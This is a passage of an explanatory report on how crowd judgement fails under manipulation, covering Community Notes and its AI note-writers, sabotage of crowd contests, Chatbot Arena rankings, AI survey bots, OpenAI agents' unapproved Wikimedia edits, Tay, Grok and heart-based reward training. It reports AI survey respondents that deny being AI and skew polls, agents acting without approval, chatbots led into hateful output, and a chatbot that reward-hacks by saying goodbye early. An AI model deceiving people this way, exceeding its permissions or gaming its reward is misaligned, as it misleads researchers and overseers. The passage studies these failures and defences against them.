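Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the bridging rule by showing misleading tweets to random samples of users, some with a note and some without. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule, the figure was 22 per cent. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

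In a larger survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent. The December result was probably too high, because the researchers had used that survey to choose among several candidate rules, and the best-scoring rule tends to owe part of its score to chance. The April survey also included some notes that fell short of the publication threshold. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

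The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked whether the tweet was "accurate", notes made no significant difference. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a claim is false and still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

Few notes get the chance to persuade anyone. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, report that people had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Of these, 7.9 per cent had helpful status, 4.0 per cent had unhelpful status and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. Yet 59.7 per cent of individual ratings were "helpful", so raters were not generally hostile.

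"Needs more ratings" is a misleading name because it covers both notes that few people have seen and notes whose raters have split along political lines. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for publication (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). More ratings might get some of those published, but a note with hundreds of ratings from two opposed camps probably needs a different audience or different wording.

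Community Notes keeps recalculating each note's status as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0 per cent of them, and 30.2 per cent of the displayed notes later disappeared. Notes about politics or health and notes on posts by influential accounts were more likely to disappear, while notes about science or the economy were less likely to.

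Ratings rose by 39 per cent as soon as a note appeared. People who usually agreed with its author became more favourable, and people who usually disagreed became less so. Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating rather than poor quality. Their main evidence is that the lost notes' quality scores rose when they reran the algorithm without each author's usual opponents. But removing opponents would raise almost any note's score in a system based on agreement between opponents. Some notes must also have crossed the threshold by luck on their first few ratings, and would have fallen back as more people rated them even if nobody had become more partisan. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordination.

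### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI programs that write notes. X was following a plan from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), in which people and AI models both write notes but only people rate them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer variant in which a model drafts a note and raters can suggest revisions as well as score it.

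R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months of AI-written notes on X. R Street, a think tank, uses the results to argue against regulating such systems. It found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and that X displayed 18.0 per cent of them, compared with 8.9 per cent of notes by people. Each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. When raters called an AI note unhelpful, the most common reason was that the post didn't need a note, and some AI notes corrected posts that were jokes.

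However, AI programs could write only about posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about anything. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones. That human rate was about twice the rate for human notes in general, and about the same as the rate for AI notes in R Street's data. Much of the AI writers' apparent advantage may therefore come from the posts they worked on.

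However, Li and Bakker's raw comparison puts the AI notes at a disadvantage. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51. Having fewer ratings lowers the AI notes' scores, because the scoring model's penalties pull a note's estimated quality towards zero unless it has enough ratings. Individual raters gave the AI notes better marks, by about ten percentage points among people near the political centre and by less towards the extremes. When the same person rated both an AI and a human note on a post, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4 per cent of the rest. These results suggest that the AI writer was slightly better at writing notes but worse at judging whether a post needed one.

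X itself now runs the largest AI writer of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company, report that in June 2026 this program wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those rated helpful, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. It achieves this partly by deleting its own notes when the early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. But some people may not have seen the post, or may have given up competing with a program that often writes a note before they do. R Street found that people's output was steady until March 2026, so there was no sign by then that they were giving up.

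Human raters still decide what appears, but they can only rate the notes they are offered. X's program uses a model to predict which posts will get a helpful note, and skips the others. In the largest feed of flagged posts, this removes 83 per cent, including about a quarter of those on which people wrote a successful note. X also limits how many notes each AI account may write, based on its record. An account whose helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10 per cent of its total may write 50 notes a day, and one at 20 per cent may write 500. These rules save raters' time, but they also give developers a reason to avoid subjects on which the two camps rarely agree, even if the corrections would be accurate.

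### Where the notes get their facts

Notes also depend on people outside the system. Miller and colleagues summarise a study by Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, which found that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. AI writers seem to rely on professionals more than human writers do. Li and Bakker's program cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9 per cent of its notes, against 0.7 per cent for people, and Reuters in 7.7 per cent, against 1.6 per cent. People more often cited posts on X.

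A crowd can decide which published evidence is persuasive, but somebody first has to gather that evidence, for example by calling the election office. This complicates the case for replacing fact-checkers with notes, as Meta began to do in the United States in 2025. If platforms stop paying for that work, the notes may get worse some time later, and the cause will be hard to trace.

### When the two camps do not agree

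The main objection to bridging is that camps can agree on a false note or split over a true one. Suppose 90 per cent of one camp finds an accurate note helpful but only 20 per cent of the other does, because it embarrasses their candidate. The average is 0.55, below note A's in the example above. The ratings would look the same if the note were clever propaganda, and the formula has no other information to tell the two apart.

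Agreement between opponents is still worth taking seriously, because people who usually disagree are less likely to share a bias, at least about politics. The notes that get through seem accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97 per cent of the notes were entirely accurate. Wojcik and colleagues had set a high threshold because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

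The drawback is that many falsehoods stay uncorrected, particularly about elections. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 notes with the most votes about the 2024 US election. They judged 11 of them accurate and necessary, but X had published only two. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading election posts and found that X had failed to display accurate notes on 209 (74 per cent), according to AP's *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail...* (2024).

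Things do not seem to have improved for the 2026 midterms. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 189 posts with false claims about the elections that October. Of these, 176 (93.1 per cent) had no note, including one that had been up for more than seven months. This percentage isn't comparable with the 2024 one, since the two organisations chose their posts differently.

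Some false posts lack a visible note because nobody proposed one, not because bridging blocked it. De la Fuente and colleagues also looked at 50 widely seen false posts about two hurricanes in 2024. Only five had a visible note. About half of the others had at least one proposed note that never qualified, and the rest had none. In a similar sample after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July, about four-fifths of the posts had no visible note, and fewer than 15 per cent of those had a proposed one. Too few people were writing notes in that case, a shortage that AI programs could relieve. NewsGuard's figure doesn't separate posts whose proposed notes never qualified from posts for which nobody proposed a note.

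Better writing may help with divisive subjects too. R Street found that X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes about politics and 5.7 per cent of human ones, though here too the AI writers were working on flagged posts. But Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* found that accurate, neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a correction.

Professional fact-checkers would like to bypass the vote in some cases. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, argues that facts need no consensus to be accurate, and that bridging lets partisans block them. He proposes that fact-checkers verify notes on urgent subjects so that these can appear without waiting for the vote. Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in this, but his point about speed is strong. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between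 a post and its note, and most people see a post within the first few hours.

People of different politics trust the notes partly because opponents have agreed on them. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that this trust would fall if notes appeared more often on contested subjects. If experts' verdicts carried the same label, the label would mean two different things, and readers who distrust experts might distrust every note. A separate label for professional checks would avoid this. TikTok already runs its version of notes alongside its fact-checking programme. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta's own Oversight Board does not consider notes an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

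Readers also need to know what a missing note means. On X, a post that nobody has checked looks the same as one whose correction most raters found helpful but one camp rejected. A label showing that raters disagree about a proposed correction would at least distinguish the two, but it would also give partisans an easy way to make an accurate correction look doubtful.

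## Testing how few people could overturn the result

A rule that works well for honest contributions may fail when some participants want the wrong answer to win. In coordinated manipulation, participants act together to produce a result that honest contributions would not have given. An organiser can often estimate in advance how many people this would take, and the calculation is short for a majority vote.

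### What share of hostile voters a majority can survive

Suppose a share h of the voters always choose the wrong option, while the others vote independently and are each right with probability p. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is then close to (1 − h)p. The majority is right only if this is more than one half, so

h < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Honest voters' chance of being right | Hostile share at which the majority fails | Hostile votes that cancel the lead of 1,000 honest voters |
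|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 20 |
| 55% | 9.1% | 100 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 200 |
| 70% | 28.6% | 400 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 600 |

The last column comes from the honest voters' expected lead. For example, 1,000 honest voters who are right 60 per cent of the time cast about 600 correct votes and 400 wrong ones, so 200 hostile votes would cancel their lead. When voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, their lead is small, and a small hostile group can decide the result.

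In groups of ordinary size, the majority becomes unreliable slightly before the number of hostile voters reaches the limit. With 1,001 voters and p at 60 per cent, the majority is right 99.7 per cent of the time if 100 of them are hostile, about 76 per cent if 150 are, and about 8 per cent if 200 are.

The organiser has to estimate p, and an estimate from a short trial is very uncertain. If people get 60 out of 100 trial questions right, their real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. The hostile share needed to overturn the result could then be anywhere from zero to about 29 per cent.

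Attackers can also choose which questions to target. In the earlier example, voters were right 70 per cent of the time unless a news story had misled them. Attackers would need 28.6 per cent of the vote on an ordinary question, but probably none on one that the story affected.

The number of people needed to overturn a numerical estimate depends on how the guesses are combined. One extra card at Plymouth with a guess of 100,000 lb would have raised the mean by about 125 lb. It would have taken about 390 absurdly high cards to raise the median to 1,236 lb, the top of the range that held the middle half of the guesses. That median would still have been off the ox's weight by only about 3 per cent.

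### Two saboteurs and a jigsaw puzzle

These calculations apply when each person has one vote or one guess. In a shared workspace, one person may be able to undo everyone else's work.

In 2011, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team to piece together five shredded documents, the last of them in more than 6,000 pieces. A team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) put images of the pieces on a virtual board, where anyone could join and move any piece. It promised $1 of the prize for each correct match, and smaller sums to whoever had recruited the person who made it. More than 3,600 people signed up. They finished the first three puzzles in four days and corrected nearly 90 per cent of each other's mistakes within minutes.

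Then someone began pulling apart pieces that others had joined. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge shows why we can't have nice things* includes an interview with the main saboteur, a software engineer identified only as Adam. He was competing in the same challenge with one friend and wrote to the UCSD team that crowdsourcing was "basically cheating". Another friend, who happened to be at his house, helped with the later attacks. Before the first attack, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle over 38 hours. One attacker undid their progress with 416 moves in under an hour.

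The UCSD team thought it was facing a large group of attackers, partly because Adam claimed to have recruited one on the internet forum 4chan. Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist who later spent six months studying the records, attributed almost all of the damage to two people using fewer than two dozen email addresses. Most of the users who had looked like attackers were innocent, and many of them had been moving pieces quickly to repair the damage.

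The team easily restored the pieces, twice, from saved versions of the board, but getting participants back was harder. No new productive players joined after the attacks, and the remaining crowd was about two-thirds as efficient as before and took nearly ten times as long to recover lost progress. In the two weeks left, it completed only about a tenth of the fourth puzzle. The prize went to a team that used computer vision software and had people check its suggestions.

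Some of the slowdown may have come from the defences. UCSD blocked accounts and internet addresses, made registration compulsory and allowed only one move every 30 seconds, but none of this stopped the decline. The speed limit also applied to honest players, and the wikis Hill and Shaw studied lost many more good edits than bad ones when they required accounts. Comparing activity before and after the attacks can't separate the effect of discouragement from that of the new restrictions.

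Sabotage also took much less work than repair. In a small attack that the organisers didn't notice at the time, one person broke 88 correct matches with 190 moves. Sixteen people needed 628 moves to restore 86 of them.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won an earlier DARPA contest despite a far higher share of false contributions. The 2009 contest was a race to find ten large balloons placed around the United States, and only 30 to 40 of the more than 200 sightings the team received were accurate. According to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), some false sightings came with fabricated pictures of people posing as DARPA officials. Filtering out the false reports took a lot of effort, but they did not erase the true ones, and the team could check a report before relying on it.

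*Crowdsourcing Dilemma* concludes from a mathematical model that open contests suit tasks on which an attack does little damage. In a bleaker analysis, Manuel Cebrian, who worked on both DARPA entries, and the game theorist Victor Naroditskiy concluded that rivals for a prize should be expected to attack each other however difficult it is, and that stronger defences may leave everyone worse off because they cost money too. That seems too pessimistic for a project like Wikipedia, where most contributors are not competing for a prize and have reputations to protect.

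### Community Notes under simulated attack

Bridging makes having many accounts less useful to an attacker, because a thousand accounts that all rate like one political camp provide support from only that camp. A coordinated group might still fake agreement between camps, and Selvam and colleagues tried to measure how vulnerable Community Notes is to this.

Researchers used ratings that X had published up to January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold for display. Of the notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7 per cent needed fewer than ten extra ratings. A more cautious assumption about the attackers' accounts reduces this to 7.0 per cent. No note that already counted as unhelpful could cross the threshold with fewer than ten.

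The test used a copy of the data, so no live note changed. It covered only the core scoring formula. X's full system also looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires some helpful ratings from both sides. Displaying a bad note also attracts more honest raters, who may vote it back down. But the test only approximated the smallest number of ratings needed, so some notes may be easier to manipulate than it suggests.

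X has since added another safeguard. It calculates a second score from ratings that it asked people to give, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. Members of a group can agree to rate the same note, but they can't choose which notes X asks them about. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters about each note, a group would need roughly 100 times as many accounts for the same number of its members to be asked. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and a fifth was an intern there, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the test with the new safeguard in place.

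Attackers may prefer to hide a good note rather than promote a bad one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated raters, because real data do not show which notes deserve publication or which raters are dishonest. The simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and ran X's code on their ratings.

When about 12 per cent of raters marked down every good note, X's code published no good notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. The code removes people who often disagree with its provisional results, and this worked while dishonest raters were fairly few. At about 12 per cent, they changed the provisional results so much that they no longer stood out.

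Dishonest raters who targeted only notes with one slant had to make up about 20 per cent of all raters to suppress all the good notes with that slant. The code published notes with the opposite slant as usual. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to slant, dishonest raters could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes with as little as 5 per cent of the total.

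Those are shares of all raters, and X had about 1.15 million of them in the data from June 2025. Five per cent would be nearly 58,000 accounts, which is a lot to organise. But the simulated attackers were trying to suppress one side's notes across the whole system. Someone who wants to hide a few dozen notes needs influence only among the people who rate those notes, and that group may be small.

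A missing note is weak evidence of sabotage, since many good notes go unpublished even without sabotage. In the simulations with only honest raters and no polarisation, the code left 30 to 40 per cent of good notes unpublished. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3 per cent unpublished. Too few ratings probably explain much of the difference.

### Five accounts in a British election

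There is less evidence of manipulation on the live site. Indicator, a news site, identified five accounts that seem to have worked together during the 2024 UK general election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected with the Conservative Party. The accounts marked down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on these tweets and regularly argued that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

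Notes on those tweets disappeared more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and it acknowledges that their arguments were sometimes correct and that they did not always succeed. Chuai and colleagues found that political notes disappear more often than most others, so the disappearances alone don't show how much effect the five accounts had.

X publishes its ratings and code, which allows a better test. Anyone can delete the five accounts' ratings, rerun the code and see which notes would have stayed up. If nearly all the lost notes would have disappeared anyway, the accounts tried to manipulate the result but mostly failed.

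### Deleting votes to see whether the winner changes

The same test works on other votes if the individual records are available. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows visitors two models' answers to the same request and asks which is better. It converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the result of a comparison depends on the gap between two scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

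chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62 per cent. The site uses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. A surprising vote therefore affects the scores much more than an expected one. If A should beat a weak model 95 per cent of the time, a loss pulls A's score down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up, because the result differs from the prediction by 0.95 instead of 0.05.

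Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner. Testing the removal of every pair of the 57,477 votes would require about 1.65 billion recalculations of the ranking, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the whole ranking. This last step confirms any change they report, but their method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the winner.

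| Ranking | Deletions that changed the winner | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (general requests) | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web searches) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (set questions, expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

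In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and came first. Both versions are now old, but the arithmetic would be the same for any two models that are nearly tied.

As the basketball figure shows, a fragile lead isn't evidence of cheating. If two contenders are almost equal, a few results will decide which comes first, and calling them joint leaders would be more informative. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's ranking was harder to overturn because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gap between the best two may have been larger. Replacing people with AI judges did not consistently make rankings harder to overturn.

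Deleting the most influential votes is a worst case. Most attackers can only add votes, but that can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. AI companies use these rankings to evaluate their models, which can give them a reason to seek a higher place.

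### False participants are getting cheaper

Adding 200 hostile votes used to require 200 people, or one person patient enough to vote 200 times. Simple bots could fill in forms, but their careless or contradictory answers often made them detectable.

AI has made it much easier for a few people to overturn a result. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI program that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading properly. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, invented people over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sports events, since their own children had grown up. When a question asked AI respondents to identify themselves, the program always answered as a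 human.

Westwood also found that the program would follow instructions to push a poll in a chosen direction. A few copies can be enough to reverse a close poll. Adding 21 false respondents to the losing side, for example, can reverse the result when 1,000 people have split 510 to 490.

As a group, the invented people named 74.8 per cent of US state capitals correctly, which is unrealistically high for the public. An organiser could include a few questions whose usual spread of human answers is known and check whether a batch of responses fits it. A program with better instructions might give as many wrong answers as people do, though, so this check may not work for long.

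In *Reply to Westwood*, survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) dispute how serious the problem is. They argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a managed panel. Panel companies keep records of each member's identity, devices and past answers, and look for unusual patterns across surveys. The researchers also object that nobody can independently check Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

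The reply's main distinction is a good one, but it gives the organiser of an open consultation little reassurance. If anyone with the link may answer, the organiser has no history to check, and a false participant has to get past only one form. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* adds that most research platforms require very little proof that a participant is human. Westwood concedes that there is no precise measure of how often AI programs actually answer surveys.

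Many real participants seem to get help from AI. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3 per cent of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though people can do that for other reasons. These participants may mean no harm, but if many of them ask the same model, their errors will be correlated.

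### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits to its sites that it believes came from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks these may have been attempts to fetch data from other sites through it. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these.

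The Wikimedia Foundation found no evidence that the OpenAI agents had used its sites to coordinate or had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Wikimedia Foundation: OpenAI agents tried to edit pages and compromise notes tool* (Greig, 2026).

So there is no sign here that agents changed what readers see in an encyclopaedia. The clearer harm was the burden on the people who run the sites. The agents made millions of automated requests and may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The Wikimedia Foundation also stresses how much effort it took to investigate the activity and work out who was responsible. Volunteers running a small wiki probably could not have carried out that investigation.

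### Running the test

An organiser can combine these methods in roughly the following order. The first four steps come before the process opens. Any attacks should target a copy of the system or its data, to avoid putting real participants' work at risk.

1. Write down which wrong result someone might want, and who would gain from it. A rival for a prize has different motives from a political campaign and may need to cause only delay.
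2. Calculate the smallest group that could produce that result. For a majority vote, use the formula above with the lowest plausible value of p. Then estimate what that many accounts would cost.
3. Give one person an hour to do as much damage as possible, and time how long several others take to repair it. If repair takes much longer, limit what one person can change.
4. Decide what to do if the result turns out to be fragile, such as announcing a tie or collecting more votes. Anyone who waits until the votes are in will be tempted to choose the remedy that favours the preferred winner.
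5. After the contributions arrive, delete the few that help the winner most and recalculate. Publish how many it took to change the result.
6. Delete whole groups, such as accounts created on the same day or people who came through the same link. If one group decides the result, find out who they are. They may be a trade union's members, whom the union quite properly told about the consultation.
7. Add simulated hostile participants, 1 per cent at a time, until the result fails. Try some who always vote wrongly and some who behave honestly until the item they care about comes up.
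8. Put the same question to a random sample of the people whose views matter, and compare the answers.

The last comparison can reveal a problem that the others do not. If false participants far outnumber honest ones, deleting a few votes will not change the result, so it will look very sturdy.

When a test fails, the organiser can add defences, but each has a limit.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Its limit |
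|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a verified phone number | Creating many accounts | Some honest people stay away, and an attacker can pay for more numbers |
| Speed limits and tests that block bots | Large-scale action by one person | They slow honest participants too, and UCSD's speed limit did not save its project |
| Attention checks | Careless answers from people | Westwood's program passed nearly all of them |
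| Removing raters who often disagree with the result | Scattered bad ratings | In Truong and colleagues' simulations, this failed at about 12 per cent, and it can remove honest dissenters |
| Looking for accounts that act together | Using the same group repeatedly | A group that acts only once is hard to spot, and honest people reacting to an attack can look guilty |
| A higher threshold, or more ratings before publication | Changing a result with a few votes | Good results appear later or not at all |
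| Saved copies of earlier work | Permanent loss | They do not bring back people who have left |
| Ratings from randomly chosen people | Gathering a group around one item | Enough of the chosen people have to respond |

For a consultation with serious consequences, random selection is probably the strongest of these defences, because an attacker can't choose who gets asked. But the organiser needs a list of real people to choose from. If the list consists of accounts that anyone can create, a random sample will contain about the same share of false participants as the list.

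## Training an AI system on its users' messages and ratings

A company that runs a chatbot may use a person's conversation, or their click on a thumbs-up button, to change how the chatbot answers everyone else. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter usually just wants the letter, whereas people who edit Wikipedia or vote on Chatbot Arena know that they are contributing to a shared project.

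The public can shape an AI model in three ways. First, companies train models on text, much of it written by people who never expected this use. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, and the effect lasts until someone trains the model again. Second, a model adapts to the text available to it when it answers, such as the user's messages, notes saved from earlier conversations, or web pages it has looked up. This does not change the weights, so the effect ends when the text is removed. Third, a company can turn people's ratings into a reward signal, a number that scores each answer during training. This also changes the weights, but by favouring some of the model's own answers over others.

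Whichever of these routes is used, the contributors have no agreed goal of improving the model. A chatbot's user may click thumbs-up because an answer was correct, because it was flattering, or because it helped them get around a restriction. No rule defines what the button is for, so nobody can object that they used it wrongly, whereas a Wikipedia editor who adds an insult to an article is breaking a rule that other editors can point to.

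### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that anyone could talk to on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) explains that the company made Tay to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and expected Tay to improve by talking to more people. Instead, Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

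Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight". It did not say how many people took part or what the vulnerability was.

The common explanation is that Tay learned the abuse from its users. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed Tay added a phrase to its vocabulary when someone told it to "repeat after me". That may be true, but many of the offensive tweets only repeated what users had told Tay to say, which requires no learning. Other tweets are harder to explain as repetition. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay could have picked this up from other users that day, from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from the text Microsoft had trained it on before the launch.

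Microsoft could have distinguished these possibilities by using a new account to ask the same question of two copies of Tay, one saved before the launch and one saved at the end of the day. If only the later copy denied the Holocaust, users had probably taught it to. Microsoft never published the mechanism. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot say vile things within a day, but much weaker evidence that a model trained on the public's messages will learn to express their views.

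Openness can't be the whole explanation either. Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had some 40 million users in China, apparently without a comparable disaster. *Tay*, a Harvard student essay, compares the chatbot with Weathernews, which collects weather reports from the public. Weathernews charged its contributors and gave them a useful purpose, while Microsoft offered Tay as entertainment, and some people amused themselves by making it praise Hitler. The Weathernews fee resembles the sixpence that Galton credited with keeping jokers out of the ox contest. But people who pay to report the weather probably differ in many other ways from people who talk to a bot on Twitter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fee or the purpose helped.

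### Grok and the posts above its replies

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation does not involve learning from users, despite the incident's resemblance to Tay.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's statement that an update on the night of 7 July mistakenly brought back some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. By removing parts of the instructions, xAI identified three that caused the trouble. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, another told it to reply like a human and be engaging, and the third said it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful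 ones. A user could therefore get an abusive reply by writing abusively, without any change to the model's weights.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If the replies improved when xAI removed the three lines, the lines contributed to the problem, but a different model might have stayed polite with the same instructions. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, Musk said he had spent hours trying to adjust Grok's behaviour through its instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which suggests a problem with the training text. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI publishes Grok's instructions but little about its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. It also traces the affair to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into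 the model. At least the line about giving offence came from the company rather than the crowd.

A smaller failure followed. xAI later said that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when someone asked for one and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People's jokes about the first failure had helped cause another, again without any retraining.

### Turning preferences into a reward

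Ratings reach the weights through a calculation. A company typically shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. It then trains a reward model, a separate AI model that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

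This is the Bradley–Terry formula from Chatbot Arena, applied to individual answers instead of whole models. A lead of 0.85 means that 70 per cent prefer A, and a lead of 2 means that 88 per cent do. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred, so a 70 per cent preference gives log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Because the reward model can also score answers that no person has rated, a fairly small number of ratings can affect the answers to millions of requests. But a score doesn't record why people preferred an answer. If some people reward accuracy and others reward flattery, both raise scores in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

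### What a heart means

A company can train a reward model to predict when users will click a heart or thumbs-up, even though each click rates one answer rather than comparing two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can add a heart to an answer they love. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on expert raters' judgements. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested versions of the chatbot with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users tried each version on at least a million prompts.

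| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often press the heart button at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The chatbot trained most heavily on hearts therefore sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

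The gain looks smaller in absolute terms. Only about one answer in 1,000 receives a heart, so a 28 per cent rise is about 280 extra hearts per million answers. In the training data, every answer without a heart counts as a failure, although the reader may have been delighted and never noticed the button. The company would have to weigh those 280 hearts against a drop in helpfulness that could affect people who never rate anything.

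Han and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the method. Expert raters follow guidelines that may not match what ordinary users want, and hearts seem to reflect something users care about. When the share of answers to which a new user gave hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still using Meta AI in the second week were 8 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. The researchers preferred the version with the smaller weight, which gained some hearts with much less damage.

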